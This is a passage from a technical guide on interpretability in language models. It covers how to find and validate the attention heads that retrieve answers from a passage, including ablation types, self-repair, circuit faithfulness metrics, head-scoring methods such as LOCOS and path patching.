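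The wording of the question needs the same care. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the question template shifted the rate of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. In Qwen3-14B, for example, a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" gave very different results. The phrasing of the false passage matters too. All four prompts should therefore use the same template, and the test should be repeated with several others.

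### Logit difference or probability

When an answer is one token long, the model produces all of it in a single step. For this reason, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) kept only facts with one-token answers in *Rewired or Gated?*, which compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. That left 764 prompts for their Llama and Qwen models and 870 for Gemma. They scored heads by their effect on the logit difference.

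The logit difference has a simple relation to the probabilities, because the softmax divides both by the same total:

logit(New) − logit(Seattle) = ln( p(New) / p(Seattle) )

The logit difference has two advantages over probability. Heads' contributions add up in logits (once the final rescaling is fixed) but not in probabilities. Probability also barely moves when the model is very confident. If "New" and "Seattle" are the only serious candidates, lowering the logit difference from 6 to 4 changes the probability of "New" from 0.998 to 0.982, while lowering it from 1 to −1 changes the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. The heads removed 2 logits in both cases, but the first effect looks negligible when measured in probability.

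The logit difference between two answers ignores every other token. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of "New" from 0.80 to 0.08 and that of "Seattle" from 0.10 to 0.01. The model now mostly outputs other tokens, but the logit difference is still ln 8, about 2.1. Reporting the two answers' combined probability alongside the logit difference would reveal this damage.

"New" is a poor substitute for "New York" because "New Orleans" and "New Delhi" also start with it. For longer answers, one can compare the summed log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. Fouilhé and colleagues used this to check scores based on the generated text, which can be wrong if a model starts with a preamble or is cut off early.

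### When passage and memory agree

Deleting the passage to see whether the answer changes, the most obvious test of dependence, fails when the model has memorized the same answer.

For example, suppose a model gives "Seattle" these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|
| True passage | 0.97 |
| No passage | 0.95 |
| Answer swapped | 0.10 |

Swapping the answer in the passage for a different one lowers the probability of the original answer by 0.87, so the model's answer depends on the passage. Deleting the passage lowers that probability by only 0.02, because the model then recalls the answer from memory. The deletion test alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model ignores the passage.

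The deletion test is still inadequate when we measure effects in logits. Deletion changes the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.5, whereas the swap changes them by 5.7.

If a context head and a memory head both push towards "Seattle", and either alone is enough to produce that answer, ablating one leaves the answer unchanged, so both look unimportant. On the answer-swapped prompt they push towards different answers, which makes their effects much easier to separate.

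The swapped prompt shows that the model follows a passage that contradicts its memory, but the model might process a passage differently when it agrees with its memory. To test this, one can run the model on the true passage and replace the suspected retrieval head's output with its output from the answer-swapped run. If the answer shifts towards "New York", then the head's output affects the answer even when passage and memory agree.

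### What to put in place of a head's output

An ablation has to replace the head's output with something, and the choice determines what the experiment tests.

- **Zero ablation** replaces the output with a vector of zeros. It removes everything the head writes, including parts that are the same on every prompt and that later layers may need.
- **Mean ablation** uses the head's average output over a set of prompts. It keeps what those prompts have in common and removes what varies between them.
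- **Resample ablation** uses the head's output on one other prompt. The value is one that the model really produces, but the result depends on the prompt chosen, so one needs to average over many.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the task being tested can't be separated from the choice of ablation. In the Space Needle example, zero ablation could identify a head that only signals that the answer should be a city. Mean ablation over prompts that all ask for a city would leave that signal mostly intact. Resampling from the true-passage prompt tests a narrower task still, because the two runs differ only in which city the passage names.

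Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Take one component and record its activation on each of two paired prompts. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ the second minus the first. Replacing the first value with v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 gives the component its value from the other prompt.

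Suppose a component's activation is 10 when the passage says New York and 6 when it says Seattle. Then m is 8 and Δ is −4. Zero ablation gives λ = 2 × 8 / (−4) = −4, which pushes the signal far beyond its value when the passage says Seattle. Replacing the activation with an average of 8 gives λ = 0, the neutral dose. But for another landmark, with activations of 9 and 8, the same replacement value gives λ = −1, which fully reverses the signal. Applying the same ablation to a whole dataset therefore gives different prompts different doses.

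Zero ablation can also change the logits through the final rescaling alone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later head or MLP could be affected. On some tokens the correct answer's logit went up, even though the head had been raising it. Removing the head made the residual stream smaller, so the final rescaling scaled up everything that was left.

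When tracing retrieved text, it is usually safest to resample activations from the paired prompt and check the result with mean ablation. An effect that appears only under zero ablation is suspect.

### Controls for generic damage

If ablating five heads stops the model from answering "New York", those heads may have carried the answer, or the ablation may have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer anything. Three controls help distinguish between these explanations.

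The first control is to ablate the same number of random heads from the same layers. Heads drawn from the whole model are a weaker control, because heads in some layers matter more for any task. Pandere and colleagues ablated five heads that seemed to favor the passage. In the base models, the share of prompts on which the model followed the passage fell by 0.83 in Gemma, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.31 in Llama. Ablating the same number of random late-layer heads made almost no difference.

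A stricter control also matches the amount of damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched their target heads in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. If a finding disappears with these sets, the size of the disturbance alone can't explain it.

The second control is a task that needs no passage. Ablating a true retrieval head should leave the model able to answer "Seattle" on the no-passage prompt. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse test. Ablating heads associated with memory badly hurt answers without a passage but had little effect on answers with one, and performance with NQ-Swap passages improved slightly. This pattern is hard to explain by general damage to the model.

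The third is the loss on ordinary text, which shows whether the model can still write normally.

The following invented numbers show what a convincing result might look like. Ablating five suspected retrieval heads reduces "New York" answers on swapped passages from 80% to 15%, while ablating five random heads from the same layers reduces them only to 77%. Ablating the suspected heads also lowers accuracy without a passage only from 95% to 94%, and hardly changes the loss on ordinary text. If accuracy without a passage had dropped to 40%, the drop to 15% would be much weaker evidence that these heads perform retrieval.

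### Self-repair

After researchers ablate an important head, later components can make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. A small change in the output therefore doesn't show that the head doesn't matter.

Kevin Wang and colleagues first saw attention heads compensate for ablated ones in GPT-2 small. They used the John-and-Mary sentences that Merullo and colleagues later used, in which the model has to continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers use this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), more than any other in circuit research. When the team ablated the heads that write "Mary", other heads raised the logit for "Mary" more than before.

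In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found self-repair in factual recall, with no passage in the prompt. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts for each test, and measured every later layer's direct effect on the top answer. Another attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

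Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the answer's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The final rescaling accounted for perhaps 30% of the repair.

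Later work shows that single ablations can badly mislead. Gong and colleagues revisited the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where three main heads help write "Mary". Ablating all three lowers the logit difference between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

To find backups like these, Gong and colleagues measured each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads. A backup has little effect in the first measurement and a large one in the second. Ranking heads by the increase separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Ranking by the increase scored 0.40 when they removed the damage-matched random sets instead of the main heads.

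The amount of repair also changes with model size, at least on this task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated retrieval heads in six Pythia models, adjusting for differences in how much the heads contribute. When the ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and slightly more, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended up 0.38 logits worse off. In the small model, certain heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the correct answer's lead, and they subtract less once the retrieval heads are ablated. In the large model, they normally subtract only 0.2. The same ablation could therefore fail to reveal a retrieval head in a small model but reveal its counterpart in a large one.

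This may be encouraging for anyone tracing a large model, but IOI prompts are only one sentence long, and production models have far more than 12 billion parameters.

### Does anything actually take over?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a later component that seems to compensate for an ablated one was already opposing it in the normal run, and is not reacting to its removal.

For example, suppose a retrieval head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later component always subtracts 30% of what that head adds, for a net contribution of 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. Ablating the head removes both its contribution and the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by 2.1 instead of 3. By Rushing and Nanda's definition this is 0.9 of self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the retrieval.

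To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength, or dose, of the signal instead of just deleting it. If a component switches on only after a loss, its response should stay flat and then jump, whereas a standing counterweight should respond linearly to the dose. They used true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same linear response, all as counterweights.

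If the later component is a counterweight, the drop of 2.1 correctly measures the head's overall contribution, and its direct effect of 3 is an overestimate. If the later component is a real backup, the ablation underestimates what the head was doing in the original run. The evidence for counterweights is good on the tasks studied, but nobody has shown that they explain every apparent backup, and three of the ten IOI heads did not fit. Testing several doses takes little enough compute to do each time.

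Components often oppose each other even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was absent from GPT-2, on which researchers developed many of these methods. In a Llama or Gemma model, the direct effect of a head in the early or middle layers may therefore overstate how much of its output survives.

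It helps to report a head's direct effect alongside its ablation effect, since a large gap between them means that later components affect the result. It also helps to ablate suspected heads both individually and as a group.

### Judging a whole circuit

Once a trace has produced a circuit, such as a retrieval head and the heads that feed it, researchers can ask three standard questions about it. Kevin Wang and colleagues popularized these questions in the study that first described the IOI circuit.

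**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit reproduces the model's behavior when one ablates everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. If these logit differences are 3 for the full model, 2 for the circuit and −1 for the fully ablated model, faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%.

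A circuit has **completeness** if it leaves nothing out. The test is to remove the same components from the circuit and the full model and check whether both lose the same amount of performance. A circuit with only the three main IOI heads fails, because the full model keeps 89% of its logit difference without them, while the circuit has no other heads to compensate. Adding the heads that Gong and colleagues identified lowered their measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

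A circuit is **minimal** if it contains no unnecessary components. Removing components one at a time isn't enough to test this, because a backup head looks unnecessary until the main head is removed.

A faithfulness score depends heavily on how it is measured. The original IOI study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got results ranging from below 0% to above 100%. The score varied with whether they ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, used mean or resample ablation, and ablated every token position or only some.

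The order of averaging also changed the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences first, as the IOI study did, gives 3.3 / 4.1, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 300%) / 2, or 188%. Results also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

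Miller and colleagues then looked at tiny models that researchers had compiled from a program, so their algorithm was known. Even in these models, the correct circuit depended on the ablation. One connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection belonged in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroyed that information, but not under resample ablation, which replaced it with an identical copy.

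A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which ablation, prompts and averaging method produced it. The spread across prompts also matters when judging a retrieval circuit, because an average near 100% can combine scores of 20% and 180%.

### What the benchmarks measure

MIB standardizes the tasks, the paired prompts and the metric so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards finding components that help. The other is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, which rewards matching the full model, and the best score is 0.

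A circuit can do well on the first score and badly on the second. For example, a circuit that leaves out the heads that lower the logit of the passage's answer can have a faithfulness of 1.3. The second score is the better guide to how the model chooses between passage and memory, because those heads are part of that choice.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues found that random circuits had a distance of 0.75 from the full model. Circuits found with a fast approximation to patching connections had a distance of 0.03 when the method used paired prompts and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. Part of this difference arises because the benchmark also evaluates circuits with paired prompts. The most successful methods overall used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which takes far fewer runs than patching them all.

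A second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. The test changes the variable inside the model and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

In a 2025 competition that used the same framework, combining several circuit-finding methods and discarding components with unstable effects both worked particularly well (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

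None of the four MIB tasks involves a long retrieved passage that contradicts the model's memory. The closest is a set of multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" A high rank on MIB is a good reason to choose a method, but it doesn't validate a circuit found with that method on 3,000 tokens of retrieved text.

### Checking a circuit from outside

All of the tests so far except the prompt comparisons intervene inside the model. An independent check is to change the input and ignore the internals. *ContextCite* (2024) does this sentence by sentence:

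1. Have the model answer with the full passage, and save the answer.
2. Split the passage into sentences.
3. Randomly drop some sentences and calculate the probability of the saved answer given what remains. Convert it to log-odds.
4. Repeat with other random selections.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its attribution score.

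The fit uses Lasso regression, which sets most weights to exactly zero. This sparsity works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs manageable.

Selecting sentences at random can detect redundant evidence that dropping one sentence at a time misses. Suppose two sentences both say that the Space Needle is in New York, and either is enough to raise the log-odds of "New York" from −3 to 3. Dropping one has no effect, so both score 0. If each run instead keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, each sentence's effect shows in the roughly half of runs that omit the other. A linear fit then gives each sentence a weight of about 3, before Lasso shrinks it slightly.

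ContextCite removes text but never changes it, so it does not solve the problem that arises when the passage and the model's memory give the same answer. With the true passage, "Seattle" stays likely whichever sentences are removed, so every weight may be near zero. The check is much more informative on the answer-swapped passage.

If a trace indicates that a retrieval head copied "New" from the first sentence, ContextCite should give that sentence most of the weight. If the weight falls on the fourth sentence, the trace has probably missed a route or followed the wrong one. Agreement is weaker evidence, since many different circuits could use the same sentence.

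The method needs many runs per answer, and *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the compute required, such as using a smaller model from the same family. But smaller models gave less accurate attributions, and they are a poor choice for checking a circuit because their own circuits may differ from the target model's. Contrastive-gradient methods need even less compute. They use the gradient of the logit difference to estimate which input tokens favor one answer over another, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and swapping one city for another is a large change.

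## Finding the heads that read the retrieved passage

Tracing usually starts at the end of the chain, with the retrieval head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and patching each one on every prompt takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore rank the heads with a score that needs less compute, then ablate the top-ranked ones. Depending on the score, the ranking reflects whether a head attends to the token the model is about to output, how much attention it gives the relevant passage, or how much its output contributes to the answer.

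### Counting copied tokens

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" and the first score for finding one. The paper used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommended that visitors to San Francisco eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

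Each time the model generates a token, a head counts as having copied it if two conditions hold:

1. The token with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle.
2. That token is the same as the one the model is generating.

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

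Only about 3–6% of heads passed that threshold in models from four families with 6 billion parameters or more, and another 45–73% never copied anything. Scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned variants, but below 0.1 between models from different families. A list of retrieval heads should therefore remain roughly valid after fine-tuning, but not for a different model family.

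When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 top-scoring heads, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores much less. When they masked fewer of the top-scoring heads, the models often gave only part of the answer, such as the sandwich without the park. Masking retrieval heads also lowered Mistral 7B's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%.

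This is good evidence that a small share of heads does most of the copying, but the score is less reliable for identifying those heads. It doesn't account for the size of the attention weight or anything about the OV circuit. It also gives zero to a head that reads the answer from a different token. For example, if an earlier head copies "New" to the full stop, a retrieval head that reads it from there scores 0 because it attends to the full stop instead of "New".

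### Attention from the question to the passage

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that the attended token match the output. Their score is the attention that an average question token gives to the relevant passage:

QRscore = (1/|q|) Σ_t Σ_j A_tj

Here t runs over the |q| tokens of the question and j over the tokens of the relevant passage. If a question has two tokens, and a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the passage from one token and 0.1 from the other, the score is 0.2. The researchers average this score over many questions. They need to know which passage is relevant but not the answer, so they can use realistic questions whose answers aren't copied word for word. Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough.

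In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also in the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score did much less damage, even though those heads were found with needle prompts.

The new score and the realistic questions each improved retrieval. Zhang and colleagues used the attention of the selected heads to pick out relevant parts of chat histories. The original retrieval heads found 81.5% of the relevant parts. Heads chosen with the new score on needle prompts found 83.4%, and heads chosen with it on the chat questions found 85.6%. The lists of heads are also fairly stable. Three separate samples of 128 questions produced three lists of 64 heads, and any two lists had at least 51 heads in common.

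The query-focused score measures attention from the question's tokens, whereas Wu and colleagues measured it from the position where the model generates each answer token. A head that attends from "Needle" in the question to the passage writes its output at "Needle", not at the final position, so that output can affect the answer only if a later head carries it further. A query-focused head may therefore be an earlier step in the circuit rather than the head that delivers the answer, although the same head could do both. Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the query-focused heads work so well.

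The score also has the usual problems of raw attention. It grows with the length of the passage and includes any attention sink at the passage's first word. When Zhang and colleagues rank passages, they repeat the calculation with "N/A" as the question and subtract the result, which removes attention that doesn't depend on the question. The same correction would be sensible when ranking heads.

### Measuring what a head writes

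*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) proposes LOCOS, a score that uses a head's output, unlike the previous two. LOCOS is designed for non-literal retrieval, in which the model has to use the meaning of a passage instead of matching and copying its words.

Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower. The question "Which landmark does Yuki live next to?" is literal because it repeats the words of the text and the answer follows them. The question "Who has been to France?" is non-literal because the model must connect France with the Eiffel Tower to answer "Yuki".

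For each head and each source position j, LOCOS calculates

φ_j = A_ij · (u_answer · W_O W_V x_j)

where u_answer is the part of the unembedding matrix that belongs to the correct answer token. This is the head's direct effect on the answer's logit, split up by where the information came from.

Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" as the model answers "Yuki" (the numbers are invented):

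| | Attention to "Eiffel Tower" | Contribution to the logit of "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 1.3 |

A score based on attention ranks head A first, but only head B raises the logit of the answer. A head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", for example, if an earlier head has already copied the name to that position. LOCOS uses the value vectors from the actual run, so it includes whatever earlier heads wrote there, but it doesn't identify those heads.

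The next step is to compare the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has n of the N tokens, then

score = Σ_needle φ_j − n/(N − n) · Σ_rest φ_j

The second term is the average contribution of the other text, scaled to the needle's length. In another invented example, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. That is 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is 4.47. The subtraction removes heads that raise "Yuki" equally from every position, perhaps because it is a common name. A high score means that the needle contributes more per token than the other text, though the other text may still contribute more in total, as it does here by a factor of twelve.

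Gema and colleagues average the score over many questions that the model answered correctly. For each question, they need one run, the answer token and the location of the needle.

On the Space Needle prompt, u_New − u_Seattle would be a better choice than u_answer. With u_answer, a head that reads the passage and raises the logits of all city names, without favoring one city over another, would score well.

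### How well LOCOS finds the important heads

Gema and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. The original retrieval score does not work on this test. The highest score of any head fell from 0.97 on literal needles to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

Their ablation replaces a head's query with its average over many prompts. The head still reads and writes, but the question no longer affects where it attends. The table shows Qwen3-8B's answers after they ablated 50 heads this way. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct one.

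| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by the retrieval score, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Top 50 by the retrieval score, on literal needles | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS with attention only | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402.

The attention-only version is the most informative control. It makes the same comparison between the needle and the rest of the text, but uses A_ij in place of φ_j. On this model, it accounts for about half of the improvement over the best list of heads from the retrieval score, and the OV circuit accounts for the rest.

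The benefit of including the OV circuit varies between models. It was large in Qwen3-32B, where the scores after ablation were 0.077 for LOCOS and 0.346 for attention only. LOCOS also did better in Gemma-3-12B, and the two were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Attention only did better in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating the top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that LOCOS is more reliable, which seems fair, but it makes sense to try both on a new model because the attention-only version requires no extra runs.

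To rule out general damage, Gema and colleagues tested the ablated models on three tasks that need no passage: naming the country a city is in, answering popular factual questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Accuracy stayed near normal, so the heads matter specifically for using the context.

The ablation test also risks being circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and ablating them might lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues therefore ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads that raise the answer's logit mainly from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. This control is weaker than it looks because a head that attends to the needle and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, and ablating such a head would not be expected to hurt performance. A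 cleaner control would ablate only heads with a large positive contribution from text outside the needle.

### The direct-path assumption

LOCOS measures only direct effects, so it assumes that later heads and MLPs leave each head's output unchanged.

This assumption favors late layers, and the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B were all in layers 29–34 of 36. To check whether that was an artifact, Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time from a run with the needle into a run where they had removed or scrambled it. Patching takes about a hundred times as much compute but includes effects through later components. The top ten heads by patching were also mostly in late layers, so the concentration there seems to be real. However, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, so a LOCOS list is better evidence about the heads as a group than about any individual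 head.

The assumption only partly explains the reversal in Gemma-3-27B. Gema and colleagues repeated the scoring with a tuned lens, a linear map for each layer trained to predict the final logits from the stream at that layer. The lens partly corrects for what later layers do. It closed most of the gap to the attention-only version when they ablated many heads, but when they ablated only a few, the heads selected with the lens were less important than those selected with plain LOCOS. Later MLPs could explain the rest, since no linear map captures what they do, but nobody has tested this.

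### Literal and non-literal retrieval use overlapping heads

Ablating the heads that LOCOS found on NoLiMa also damaged literal retrieval in five of the six models, though more slowly. The two kinds of retrieval therefore share some heads. Some heads probably write the answer in both cases, and others only when the question and the passage use different words.

The LOCOS heads also matter for tasks other than those used to find them. Ablating 50 of them in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects as characters carry them from room to room. The results were less clear in other model families. In both Gemma models and OLMo, ablating the heads with the highest retrieval scores reduced MuSiQue accuracy more than ablating the LOCOS heads did. The LOCOS heads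 were the most important group in only 6 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

### The active heads change from token to token

All three methods average over many prompts and produce a fixed list. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, argue that this hides how much the active heads vary from token to token. They applied Wu and colleagues' two conditions to each generated token separately and called a head active if it met both. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical token, but 238 were active at least once. The set of active heads also changed quickly, with an overlap of 0.28 between one token and the next, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

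Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with fixed lists of the best heads on average. The overlap was 0.35 with the top 20 and fell to 0.12 with the top 100. They take this as evidence that even a long fixed list misses most of the active heads, but their numbers show the opposite. The overlap has to be small when one set has 100 heads and the other has 13. Since at least 100 heads are in one set or the other, an overlap of 0.1236 means that the sets share at least 12.36 heads on average:

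| Fixed list | Overlap | Active heads on the list, out of 12.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.3512 | at least 7.0 |
| Top 50 | 0.2106 | at least 10.5 |
| Top 100 | 0.1236 | at least 12.4 |

So the active heads vary, but nearly all of them come from the same tenth of the model's heads. A list of 20 heads is too short, but a list of 100 leaves out very little.

The ablation results are better evidence that the variation matters. At each token, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to find the active heads, masked those heads, and generated the token again. This hurt performance far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. Other heads became active in response, including several from the top 20, but they couldn't make up for the loss. The test was harsh, though, because the model had to reproduce a long random string and a single wrong character counted as complete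 failure.

Choosing heads for each token helps only somewhat. Lin and colleagues used five heads at a time to select which parts of a text a model could see while answering questions that require combining several facts. Choosing the heads for each token, instead of using a fixed five, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.51 to 0.56 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.34 to 0.36, but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.54 to 0.50.

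A trace should score heads at the token under study, because the heads that supply "New" in the answer "New York" may not be the ones that supply "York".

### Heads that match words in the question

In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how these heads find the right place in a long text. In their system, a few retrieval heads select 2,048 tokens of the text for the model to reread. The researchers chose the 16 heads that attended most to the answer from the question tokens. The model processes the text and the question separately, so it can index the text before anyone asks a question.

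In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen heads behave like induction heads. On repeated random tokens, they gave an average of 19.5% of their attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, compared with 2.3% for other heads. With real questions, when a word in the question also appeared in the text, they gave 9.0% of that word's attention to the tokens right after its occurrences, compared with 0.4% for other heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen heads attended to the matching word itself. The heads in both models match words, but a test for induction alone would miss the ones in Qwen.

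Matching words predictably fails when the question shares words with only some of the relevant text. In one task, the text gives a variable a value, then sets a second variable equal to the first, and so on through five scattered statements. The question asks which variables have that value, but the value appears only in the first statement. The heads never selected all five. When Ma and colleagues added the missing statements to the selection, Llama's score on texts of 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8, so the model could combine the statements once it had them.

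Ma and colleagues conclude that the heads miss evidence that shares no token with the question. This fits the results on chains of variables, but the system's design is also part of the problem there. The model reads the question without the text, so a query can't include anything it has just found in the text. When the model read the text and question together, 16 heads chosen at the final position found 80% of the variables in texts of 32,000 tokens, compared with 41% for the system's own heads.

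The conclusion is also too strong for single facts. On NoLiMa, the selection included the needle in 73% of cases with 8,000 tokens of text, 36% with 32,000 and 8% with 128,000. A keyword search found it in 16%, 0% and 1% of cases at the same lengths. The heads must therefore respond to related meanings as well as identical words, but they do so much less reliably in long texts.

### Choosing a detector

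The right method depends on how the answer relates to the passage:

| Kind of answer | Where to start | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copied word for word | Retrieval score at each answer token | Heads that read the answer from another position |
| Expressed in different words | LOCOS, with the attention-only version as a check | Heads that work through later components |
| Combined from several passages | Query-focused score for each relevant passage, plus LOCOS at the answer | Heads that connect one fact to the next |

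The MuSiQue results suggest that no single score is enough to find the heads when an answer combines several passages. It seems best to merge the top heads from several methods and ablate them as a group. The ablation should use different questions from those used to find the heads.

All of these methods work best on facts that the model could not have learned in training. The needle test was designed to use such facts, so a high score doesn't show what the head does when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training.

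### Why a list of heads is not a circuit

A circuit includes the connections between components, which none of these scores measure. The scores can also miss important heads. When Ma and colleagues masked their 16 heads, Llama's score fell from 82.5 to 54.4. Masking random sets of 16 heads from the same layers usually did little damage, with a median score of 79.3, but 3 of the 23 sets were at least as harmful as the chosen heads. Each of the five most harmful sets included one of two heads in layer 8. Masking one of these alone lowered the score by 17 points, yet neither was among the 16. These two heads may direct the attention of later heads, but the experiment doesn't show what they do.

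The same list of heads can also belong to different circuits. Suppose two retrieval heads each add 1.5 to the logit difference between "New" and "Seattle". In one model, both heads get the information about the Space Needle that their queries need from the same earlier head. In another, each gets it from a different earlier head. LOCOS would give the two retrieval heads the same scores in both models. But if no other component compensates, removing an earlier head that supplies this information would lower the logit difference by 3 in the first model and by only 1.5 in the second.

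## Tracing which earlier heads direct a retrieval head

Suppose we have found a retrieval head that attends from the final position to "New" and raises that token's logit. The head attends there because its query at the final position matches its key at "New", and both are computed from information that earlier components wrote. Path patching finds those components by rerunning the model with one connection altered at a time. Two newer methods, ACC++ and UNPACK, need only one run.

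### Path patching

Ablating an earlier head affects every later component that reads from it, so the result can't show whether the head acts through the retrieval head or by some other route. Path patching changes only what one head sends to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the method to study GPT-2 small. The method needs an original prompt, a counterfactual prompt that lacks the information under study, a sending head, and a receiver (the query, key or value of a later head).

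1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs recompute.
3. During that run, record what the receiver's query (or key, or value) would have been.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's query to the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute.
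5. Measure the change in the logit difference, and average it over many prompt pairs. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops the sender's output from reaching the receiver through a third head. The output can still pass through an MLP, so "direct" here means only that no other head lies in between.

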